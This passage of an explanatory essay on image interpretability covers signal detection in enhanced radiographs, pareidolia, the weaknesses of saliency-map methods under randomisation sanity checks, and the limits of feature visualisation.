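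where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The theory calls d′ the viewer's sensitivity. Radiologists use the same word for the hit rate, and call 1 minus the false-alarm rate specificity.

Suppose a viewer starts with d′ = 1 and k = 1.5. Doubling the contrast leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, so d′ remains 1. If the viewer doesn't allow for the stretch and still says yes at the same apparent strength, the threshold falls to 0.75 in units of the noise. The table compares this with an enhancement that does separate pattern from noise, for 100 images with the pattern and 100 without it.

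| | d′ | k | Hits | False alarms | Share of yes answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 1 | 1.5 | 31 | 7 | 82% |
| Contrast doubled, same apparent threshold | 1 | 0.75 | 60 | 23 | 72% |
| Pattern better separated from noise | 1.75 | 1.5 | 60 | 7 | 90% |

Both enhancements nearly double the hits, so counting hits alone would not distinguish them. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Doubling the contrast raises the share of correct answers from 62 to about 69 per cent because the original threshold was too strict for a set in which half the images contain the pattern, but the viewer is no better at distinguishing images with the pattern from those without it.

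An experiment with dental X-rays resembles the case in the second row. Ruiz, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Brightness and contrast adjustments influence proximal caries detection on handheld X-ray radiographs*, asked five radiologists to look for decay on 80 tooth surfaces. Detailed three-dimensional scans had shown that 53 were decayed and 27 were sound. The radiologists saw each X-ray in five versions, in random order. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the published averages.

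| Brightness and contrast | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30% brightness, +30% contrast | 0.56 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| −15% brightness, +15% contrast | 0.53 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| Original | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| +15% brightness, −15% contrast | 0.45 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| +30% brightness, −30% contrast | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 1.64 |

The hit rate was more than half again as high for the highest-contrast version as for the palest, and the false-alarm rate was nearly three times as high, but d′ was the same for both. By this calculation, the adjustment mostly changed how willing the radiologists were to report decay.

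Ruiz and colleagues interpret their results differently, concluding that the palest setting impairs diagnosis. The area under the ROC curve was lowest at that setting, at 0.67 compared with 0.73 for the original images, but this difference was not statistically significant. The differences in false alarms were not significant either, so the calculation is suggestive at best. There were only 27 sound surfaces, so a single mistake changes a radiologist's false-alarm rate by almost 4 percentage points. Brightness and contrast also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

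*Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (Dogan and Biltekin, 2026) reports a quite different result for sharpening. Twenty final-year dental students looked for dark areas around the roots of 224 front teeth in 56 X-rays of the whole jaw. They saw each X-ray in its original form, sharpened by unsharp masking, and blurred with a Gaussian filter, with at least a week between versions. Sharpening raised the hit rate from 52.5 to 78.2 per cent and lowered the false-alarm rate from 16.8 to 9.8 per cent. Blurring lowered the hit rate to 40.2 per cent and did not significantly change the false-alarm rate.

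By the same formulas, d′ is about 1.0 for the originals, 2.1 after sharpening and 0.6 after blurring. The threshold for saying yes became slightly stricter after sharpening, so a greater readiness to say yes cannot explain the gain. The earlier calculation, in which sharpening reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of a broad bump, does not conflict with this result because it assumed independent noise in every pixel. In a jaw X-ray, the main obstacle is probably overlapping anatomy, and sharpening strengthens the edge of a lesion relative to the smooth shadows around it.

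The improvement in hits may partly reflect greater confidence, because Dogan and Biltekin counted "uncertain" as a no. The area under the ROC curve, which uses the whole rating scale, also rose, from 0.737 to 0.876. Dogan and Biltekin caution against assuming the same benefit for experienced radiologists, who might mistake halos created by sharpening for disease.

*Improving Endodontic Radiograph Interpretation with TV-CLAHE for Enhanced Root Canal Detection* tested several enhancements on difficult dental X-rays and reported larger gains. Four evaluators detected 51 to 56 per cent of root canals in the original images, 58 to 64 per cent after contrast-limited equalisation and 93 to 98 per cent after a modified version of it. These rates correspond to the hits column of the worked example. Without the matching false alarms, they don't establish that the evaluators became better at telling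 a canal from a shadow.

None of these experiments used network activations, so the size of a gain in radiology is little evidence of how much contrast enhancement would help with an activation map. Dentists know what decay looks like and where it occurs, and Zimmerman and colleagues showed their physicians the exact blob and its possible position. A researcher looking through a network's channels often has no such template and may accept any striking shape, which creates many more opportunities for false alarms. The researcher also usually has no equivalent of a three-dimensional scan to reveal them afterwards. The distinction between d′ and the threshold still applies, because it concerns how a viewer turns uncertain evidence into an answer, whatever the picture shows.

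### The Shroud of Turin

The Shroud of Turin is a linen cloth with a very faint image of a man, and researchers have processed photographs of it for decades to bring out more detail. According to *GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023), a review of biases in forensic work, Di Lazzaro and colleagues used the cloth in 2013 as an example of how such processing can mislead. They argued that enhancing both old and recent photographs had led researchers to perceive inscriptions and other patterns that do not exist.

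In 2004, Fanti and Maggiolo processed a photograph of the back of the Shroud from a book and presented the result as a hidden second face. They processed the known face on the front in the same way for comparison. When Di Lazzaro and colleagues enlarged one of these processed pictures, they could make out two faces that nobody had claimed were on the cloth, one resembling the Shroud's in the top left and another in the bottom left.

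Their explanation is that the eye can distinguish only a limited range of contrast at once, so people struggle to judge a low-contrast image without processing. But processing also makes accidental variations visible, and the brain, which is good at completing partial information, can assemble these false details into something familiar.

The extra faces work as an informal control. If the same processing produces faces where nobody expects one, then the appearance of a face is weak evidence that someone or something put it there. The back of the cloth could still have a real face among the accidental ones, and a face at a position predicted beforehand would be better evidence than one found by searching the whole picture. But the burden of proof is on those who claim to see the inscriptions and the second face.

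Casu and colleagues add their own case, a murder investigation in which a technical consultant had to determine whether a car had a passenger. The consultant processed frames from a surveillance camera and saw a face in the front seat. The supposed face was a pale spot that disappeared as the car moved and reappeared as a dark one. Casu and colleagues think it was a reflection distorted by video compression.

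Fifteen students without any background viewed a selection of the frames and answered the question "What do you observe in this image?" Only two of their 165 answers definitely identified a human face. This suggests that the consultant's expectation contributed a good deal to what he saw, but nobody knows for certain whether the car had a passenger. The students may have missed a real face because they didn't know what to look for. In signal detection terms, the consultant and the students probably had different thresholds for reporting a face, and only a test on frames with known answers could show whose judgement was more accurate.

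### Faces in random noise

Seeing faces or objects in random patterns is called pareidolia. It is common in healthy people, and some patterns cause it more often than others. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) proposes two simple mathematical models of when it should happen most, and tests their shared prediction on people.

Their first model treats a random image as a sum of fixed patterns, from coarse to fine, each multiplied by a random number. The random number for pattern i is normal with mean 0 and variance σᵢ². A face corresponds to a particular set of numbers aᵢ, and the viewer tolerates deviations with variance γᵢ². The probability density for a match on pattern i is then

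P(aᵢ) = exp(−aᵢ² / 2(σᵢ² + γᵢ²)) / √(2π(σᵢ² + γᵢ²)),

and the score for the whole face is the product over all patterns.

Each factor is largest when σᵢ² + γᵢ² = aᵢ². Some randomness therefore makes a match more likely where the face has strong structure, meaning that aᵢ is larger than the viewer's tolerance, but only makes one less likely where the face has little structure. Faces, like most natural images, have most of their strength in coarse patterns. Noise with too little variety therefore cannot form a face, and noise with a lot of fine detail almost always disrupts one, so the most face-like noise should lie in between.

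The second model uses features instead. It divides a face into four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and scatters each kind of feature over the image at random, with an average of λ per region. To look like a face, every region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three. The probability is

P = λ⁴e^(−16λ),

which is largest at λ = 1/4, where it is about 1 in 14,000. At λ = 0.05 it is about 1 in 360,000, because there are too few features, and at λ = 1 it is about 1 in 9 million, because wrong features get in the way. These numbers are for a face at one position and of one size. A large picture offers many positions and sizes, so the chance of finding a face somewhere in it is much higher.

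Hamilton and colleagues generated noise images and filtered out fine detail using nine filter widths, with larger widths letting through more detail. They asked 14 people to report how many faces they saw in each image, from 0 to 9, and each person made 270 judgements. The images contained only noise, so every face reported was a false alarm.

People reported the most faces at a width of 16, in the middle of the range, and fewer with both coarser and finer noise. The peak was at or near this width for everyone, including those who reported few faces overall. Two groups saw different sets of random images and gave similar results, so a few images that happened to resemble faces cannot explain the peak. People kept spending time on the finest noise, which suggests that they had not given up looking. Face-detection software showed a similar peak on noise of the same type.

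The instructions encouraged participants to report faces readily. Participants were told that there were no correct answers and that they should count anything, human or animal, that they felt was some kind of face. The experiment therefore shows which noise produces the most false faces, but it provides much less evidence about how often people would see faces in noise without being asked to look for them. The students who looked at the surveillance frames were asked a neutral question and hardly ever reported a definite face, although their pictures were very different.

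Extending these findings from noise to filtered activation maps is an inference. Multiplying every value by a constant makes faint noise visible but doesn't change its mixture of coarse and fine detail, so it should not move a map towards or away from the peak. Smoothing does change the mixture. If the filter width counts cycles across the picture, a width of 16 corresponds to blurring fine speckle with a Gaussian filter about 1 per cent as wide as the picture, or a little over 2 pixels for a picture 224 pixels wide. Quite light smoothing could then be enough to make noise look like something.

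By the same reasoning, a map of 14 by 14 cells, enlarged to fill the screen, is on the coarse side of the peak, because it can hold at most 7 cycles in each direction. Observers can still see false structure in a map this coarse. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 1983 demonstration by Campbell in which people saw human and animal faces in a 12 by 12 grid of random black and white squares. A noisy activation map of about that size looks much the same after thresholding.

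## Saliency maps that redraw the edges of the input

Some saliency methods copy the outlines of objects from the input photograph. A bird in such a map may therefore be no evidence of what the network learned, even though its outline is really there, unlike a face that a viewer imagines in random noise. Researchers developed several of these methods to make noisy maps clearer.

### The gradient map and its noise

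The simplest saliency map shows a gradient. An image classifier computes a score S for every class and chooses the class with the highest score. For a given class, the map's value at pixel i is

Mᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's brightness xᵢ changes. If Mᵢ is 3, making the pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Software computes the values for all pixels together by backpropagation, which starts at the score and works back through the layers.

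Gradient maps tend to be brighter around the object but are full of speckle. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the gradient fluctuates too fast to be meaningful at a single point. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked varied widely. Such fluctuation is plausible because most image networks contain ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, and the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

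Their remedy is to add noise to the photograph many times and average the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × the sum of M(x + noise) over n noisy copies.

In SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues averaged the saliency maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. They judged by eye that the averaged maps were much more coherent.

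Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the speckle marks anything useful. They replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random pixels and trained a network on the result. The corner contained no information about the class, but the gradient maps were not blank there. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. Some of the speckle may instead accurately show a useless sensitivity, which seems a better reading because the gradient is an exact derivative. A non-zero value in the corner means that the score reacts to those pixels, even though reacting to them cannot help the network.

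### What deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard

Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used on AlexNet, gives cleaner pictures by changing the calculation. So does guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* as a variant that works for more kinds of network. Both differ from the ordinary gradient only at the ReLUs. Let y be the total that enters a ReLU on the way forward, and R the signal that reaches it on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the rules as follows:

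- The gradient passes R on if y is positive.
- Deconvolution passes R on if R is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on if both are positive.

In all other cases the ReLU sends back zero.

A network with two input pixels and three units shows the difference. The pixels are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Unit A computes x₁, unit B computes x₂, and unit C computes x₂ − x₁, which is −1, so its ReLU outputs zero. The score is 3A − 2B + 4C = 6 − 2 + 0 = 4.

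| Unit | y | R | Gradient sends back | Deconvolution sends back | Guided backpropagation sends back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each unit passes its signal back to the pixels, multiplied by its forward weights. The gradient map is then 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second, which is correct because brightening the second pixel slightly would lower the score. Deconvolution gives −1 (3 − 4) for the first pixel and 4 for the second, so both signs are wrong. It discards the negative signal from unit B but keeps a signal from unit C, which is off and has no effect on the score. Guided backpropagation gives 3 and 0, so the first pixel is right but the second pixel's evidence against the class is hidden. In a deep network, this selection of signals is repeated at every ReLU layer.

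### The finishing steps

Software commonly takes the absolute values of the gradients before displaying a saliency map. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made maps of ImageNet photographs clearer, possibly because a gradient's sign depends on the object's background. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are evidence for a ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

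Taking absolute values also turns differences in variability into differences in brightness. Suppose the gradients vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the background and 3 on the object. The gradients average zero in both regions, but their absolute values average about 0.8 in the background and 2.4 on the object, so the object stands out.

The software then clips the map at its 99th percentile so a few huge gradients don't make everything else look black. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, reused Smilkov and colleagues' normalisation to display maps from several other methods.

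Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear network, where the score S is the sum of wᵢxᵢ, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what pixel i contributes to the score. But multiplication can also copy edges from the input into the map. If six neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the gradient is 0.5 at all of them, the product is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The map has a sharp edge that the gradient did not have. A pixel with the value 0 is always 0 in the map, so if 0 means black, the map can't highlight a black ball even when the network correctly detects it.

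Multiplying an input by random gradients also produces a map that resembles the input. If the gradient at each pixel is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the absolute value of its product with the pixel value xᵢ averages 0.8σ|xᵢ|, which is proportional to the input's magnitude. Suppose a white digit fills a fifth of a black picture. Two independent sets of such gradients then produce absolute maps with a correlation of 0.58. Keeping the signs reduces the correlation to zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, multiplied inputs by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the structure of the input dominated the result, especially when much of the picture was blank.

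### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A map that explains a trained network should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

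A separate test uses new networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they have memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network can do no better than guess on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the photograph. Grad-CAM adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each channel by its average gradient, and sets negative totals to zero.

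| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Digit still visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Practically unchanged | Changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit |

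Multiplying guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM gave maps that also changed little when the weights were randomised. SmoothGrad's maps did change, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, notes that the one for a bird became a noisy picture of edges rather than pure noise.

The result for gradient × input and integrated gradients depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

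- the rank correlation between the pixels of two maps, using absolute values
- the same correlation with the signs kept
- SSIM, an index that compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still looked similar by eye and scored as similar on the other three measures. The calculation with the white digit predicts this difference between signed and absolute values. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and every average score was within 0.005 of zero. High scores therefore indicate shared structure, but they don't show whether it came from the network or the photograph.

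Their most striking example is a hand X-ray from a task where the network estimates a child's bone age. They drew a guided backpropagation map for a trained network and another for the same network with random weights. The two maps are practically indistinguishable. A doctor could find the trained network's map persuasive because it picks out the bones, but the map from the network with random weights picks them out too.

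An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like these saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In a uniform region, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient varies between pixels and the edge shows up in the map.

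Even the plain gradient can mark an edge without any training. An example is a row of pixels that jumps from brightness 1 to brightness 5, passed through the untrained filter (1, −2, 1.5) and a ReLU. The filter's weights add up to 0.5. Its total is positive everywhere except at the first bright pixel, where it is 1 − 10 + 7.5 = −1.5 and the ReLU switches off. The gradient is therefore 0.5 along the whole row except at three pixels at the edge, where it is −0.5, 2.5 and −1. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle carries over to deeper networks.

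### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues give a more specific account of guided backpropagation. They analyse a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and an output layer with random weights. For an image patch y, guided backpropagation adds up the filters w that responded to the patch (w·y > 0) and have a positive output weight, with each filter multiplied by that weight.

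Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to the patch y all point partly along y. When the method adds many of them together, the parts along y accumulate and the sideways parts cancel, so the sum looks like the patch. Repeating this for every patch and overlaying the results gives an approximate copy of the image. The class makes no difference because it affects only which random filters drop out.

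The ordinary gradient also keeps negative output weights, so about half of the responding filters are subtracted. The patch then cancels too, leaving only noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this simple network, because it includes filters that did not respond. But with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, those filters mostly drop out and deconvolution also recovers the image.

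The recovery needs enough filters for the cancelling to work, but the number needed is lower when the filters are small. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In experiments, Nie and colleagues got a recognisable image of a cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters. A random network that connected each of its 4,096 units to every pixel gave only noise.

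Training does affect the maps somewhat. In a trained VGG-16, another image classifier, guided backpropagation leaves out much of the background, whereas with random weights it reproduces every detail. Nie and colleagues traced the difference to the convolutional layers, whose trained filters ignore some patches. Randomising the later layers, which combine the evidence into class scores, had little effect. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found practically no change between trained and random weights, though in different networks.

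Guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps therefore contain something learned, but it has little to do with the chosen class. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues drew maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps for the two classes differed far more than the guided backpropagation or deconvolution maps did. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

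### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute some of the failures to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map could reasonably highlight it, and the trained network's map should too. The two maps then agree because there is nothing else to highlight, so their agreement does not show that the method ignores the network.

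They built tasks in which the right answer lies in only part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network had random weights, and only the espresso after training. It also passed the tests in which the network had to detect whether half a digit was missing or identify a shape added beside a digit.

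These are good tests because the correct map is known in advance, but the evidence consists of example maps that readers compare by eye. The results also don't contradict the theory of image recovery. Training on these pairs probably made the convolutional filters unresponsive to the irrelevant group, so its patches were filtered out. Guided backpropagation could then show the remaining patches without indicating which class they support.

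Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test scores similarity. For each pair of patches, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, so its similarity is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect result. Noisy gradient maps benefit from this, so the test can't rank the methods that pass it.

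Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers still produce strong activations in some places and weak ones in others, and the strong ones usually contribute most to the layers above. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations, and the larger group's contribution to a random unit is positive, then by their theorem the smaller group has about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more. Randomisation has even less effect on networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed similar, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

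They also found a conflict with another kind of test. They blurred the patches that each method marked as most important in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which is evidence that it finds patches the network uses. But blurring changes a patch most where it has edges, so an edge detector might also do well, and they did not test one.

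The objections cast more doubt on the gradient's pass than on guided backpropagation's failure. Noise can help a bad method pass the test, but it cannot explain why a map looks nearly identical after randomisation. The argument about surviving lower layers does not apply to the bone X-ray example, where every weight in the network was random. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the test as a check of whether randomisation affects a map at all.

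The case for dismissing integrated gradients is weaker. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that the method passes the test if the map keeps its signs. The signed correlations in the original experiment are consistent with this. The failure there comes mainly from displaying absolute values.

### The test since 2025

Researchers still use several forms of the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. It also describes a 2024 revision by Hedström and colleagues that averages results over noisy copies of the input. This should make the results less dependent on chance features of a single image, but averaging alone does not stop a noisy method from scoring well.

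Some recent scores still have that weakness. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and subtracts the absolute correlation between the maps from 1, so pure noise would get nearly the maximum score. It also shuffles the input's pixels and checks that the map changes, but an edge detector would easily pass that check.

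*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test more convincingly. Its maps look like the output of an edge detector, so it compared maps from a trained network with maps from a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet photographs. The marked regions overlapped by only 4 per cent (shared area divided by combined area), whereas an edge detector would have marked the same regions both times. The correlation of 0.28 between the maps suggests that they still share some structure, perhaps from the photograph or the architecture.

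Failing the randomisation test can be informative even when only some layers are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges Binder and colleagues' criticism and keeps the test as one diagnostic among others. It reports that maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. Some similarity was expected because the convolutional filters were intact. But those three layers turn the filters' output into class scores, so a map that stays the same when they are randomised cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another.

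Passing the randomisation checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

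## Images synthesised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from random noise rather than a photograph, so it has no outlines to copy. The software changes the noise in small steps until the image strongly activates a chosen unit. The finished image may look like fur, wheels or the head of a bird. But the method rarely works unless the researcher restricts the kinds of image that the optimisation can produce, and this restriction may be responsible for some of what people recognise.

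### Climbing the gradient

Suppose a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the image x. The software looks for an image that maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural in some specified way, and λ is the penalty's weight. It repeatedly applies the update

x ← x + η × ∂[a(x) − λR(x)]/∂x,

where η is a small step size. Each step brightens the pixels whose brightening would raise the total and darkens those whose brightening would lower it. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this resembles the training of a network, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The search ends at a local maximum, which need not be the highest one.

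The target can be a single unit, a whole channel or the score for a class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the version of the method that later work treats as standard. It reports better images from class scores than from class probabilities. A common explanation is that a probability also depends on the other classes. If a network has only the classes "cat" and "dog" and gives both a score of 2, the probability of "cat" is 50 per cent. Lowering the score for "dog" to −5 raises the probability of "cat" to 99.9 per cent without making the image any more like a cat.

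### Why unpenalised images are full of fine texture

Without a penalty, the optimisation produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand why, but they think an important cause is the way networks shrink their activation maps, by pooling or by moving a filter several pixels at a time.

A one-dimensional example shows how the second of these can create stripes. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixel 4 once. If all the filter's weights are 1 and the unit sums the filter's outputs, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 from pixel to pixel. Every step adds the same stripes to the image. With η = 0.01, neighbouring pixels differ by 1 after 100 steps, the whole range from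 black to white if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

The unit does respond to such patterns, so they are not false in themselves. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. But photographs rarely contain these patterns, so they reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs.

### Penalties, jitter and generators

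A frequency penalty discourages fine texture directly, for instance by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image combines a coarse striped pattern of strength c with a fine one of strength h, whose stripes are ten times as close together. If the unit's activation is c + 2h, it responds twice as strongly to the fine pattern, so without a penalty each optimisation step adds twice as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one.

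Differences between neighbouring pixels grow in proportion to frequency, so a penalty on their squares has the form

R = (c² + 100h²) / 2.

The maximum is now at c = 1/λ and h = 2/(100λ), which makes the fine pattern a fiftieth as strong as the coarse one. The picture shows a soft, coarse shape even though the unit prefers fine stripes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that frequency penalties suppress real fine features, such as edges, along with the noise.

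Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, and researchers often add small rotations and changes of scale. The stripes in the filter example are fixed to the network's grid, so moving the image by one pixel swaps the bright and dark ones. Stripes that repeat every two pixels keep only 3 per cent of their strength when averaged over all whole-pixel shifts from −16 to 16, while a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 83 per cent. Jitter therefore favours shapes that still excite the unit when they move slightly. This requirement is more natural than smoothness, because a real object stays the same object when the camera moves.

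Researchers can also build the restriction into the optimisation steps. The standard method describes the image as a sum of waves and rescales them so that the search moves more slowly towards high frequencies. In the example with c and h, taking steps a hundredth as large for the fine pattern again makes it a fiftieth as strong as the coarse one, even with no penalty (λ = 0). In principle, rescaling changes the route of the search but not the location of the maxima. In practice, the software stops after a fixed number of steps, 2,560 for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. The paper could not establish whether rescaling only speeds up the search or also steers it to different maxima.

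Learned image generators impose the strongest restriction. A generator is a separate network, trained on photographs, that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The software adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels, so every image it can produce looks more or less like a photograph. If the unit responds to black and white stripes and the generator was trained on pictures of animals, the result will probably be a zebra with legs, a head and some grass, none of which the unit responds to.

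### The penalty as a hidden assumption

All these methods make the image easier to recognise by adding information that doesn't come from the unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this in terms of probability. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

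The second factor is an assumption about what images look like, and it does not depend on the unit or the network. If the penalty favours smooth images, smooth shapes in the result are not evidence that the unit responds more strongly to smooth shapes.

Even a perfect assumption about images would not make the synthesised image typical, because the most probable image can be unlike almost all the others. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number varies independently around mid-grey with a normal distribution, the most probable image is uniformly grey, but almost every image drawn from the distribution is speckled. An image that maximises a unit's activation may similarly exaggerate the features that excite the unit to a degree not found in any photograph.

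Zhou and colleagues also show that an additional objective can transform an image with little change in the activation. They generated images for one feature of the vision model DINOv3 while also optimising how well each image matched a fixed text, as scored by CLIP, a network that compares images with text. In four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text score rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed completely. Someone who saw only the last image would probably attribute its subject to the feature, although most of it came from the text. This is a single example with a deliberately added objective, but a penalty or generator could have the same effect less visibly.

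The best check would be to run the same optimisation on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a weaker comparison by synthesising images for random combinations of units in a trained network. These images often seemed interpretable too, though less often than images for single units. Random combinations still mix learned features, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the penalty. But it does show that a meaningful-looking image is weak evidence that a unit has a special role, particularly since people readily see faces in noise. The same caution applies to activation atlases, which arrange many synthesised images on a map.

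### Comparing synthesised images with photographs inside the network

If a synthesised image shows what a "cat" unit detects in photographs, it should activate the earlier layers in much the same way as photographs of cats do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They used units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They synthesised ten images for each of ten randomly selected classes, using the standard method.

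At each layer they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They compared synthesised images with photographs of the same class, and used two comparisons between photographs as reference points. Their score is

(r_synthesised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different),

where r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class and r_different the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that synthesised cats resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that they resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do.

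The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers would matter little, because two images of cats can have quite different edges and colours. But the scores were still low in layers that respond to parts of objects, according to earlier work on the same network.

The score can be unstable where the two reference points are close together. If they differ by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the measured correlation moves the score by half its range. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. Random error would probably not keep the score near 0 across so many layers. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

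An anonymous reviewer asked whether the synthesised images fail simply because the network never saw anything like them in training. To test this, the researchers used two other collections of photographs, one containing only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object from that collection still activated the network more similarly to each other than synthesised images did to photographs of the same class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the failure, though synthesised images may be much further from the training data than any photograph.

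Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This goes a little further than their test supports, because the test compares all the activations in a layer, including those caused by backgrounds. An image that isolated exactly what the unit responds to would lack the background activations, and so would be somewhat less similar to photographs of its class. But it should still resemble those photographs more than photographs of unrelated classes, and through most of the network the synthesised images did not. This is strong evidence against taking the images at face value, but it covers only class units in one network.

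More seriously, researchers can build networks whose feature visualisations do not match how the networks behave on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

Feature visualisation at best finds the inputs that activate a unit most and least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing these inputs is not, in general, enough to predict the unit's activation for other inputs.

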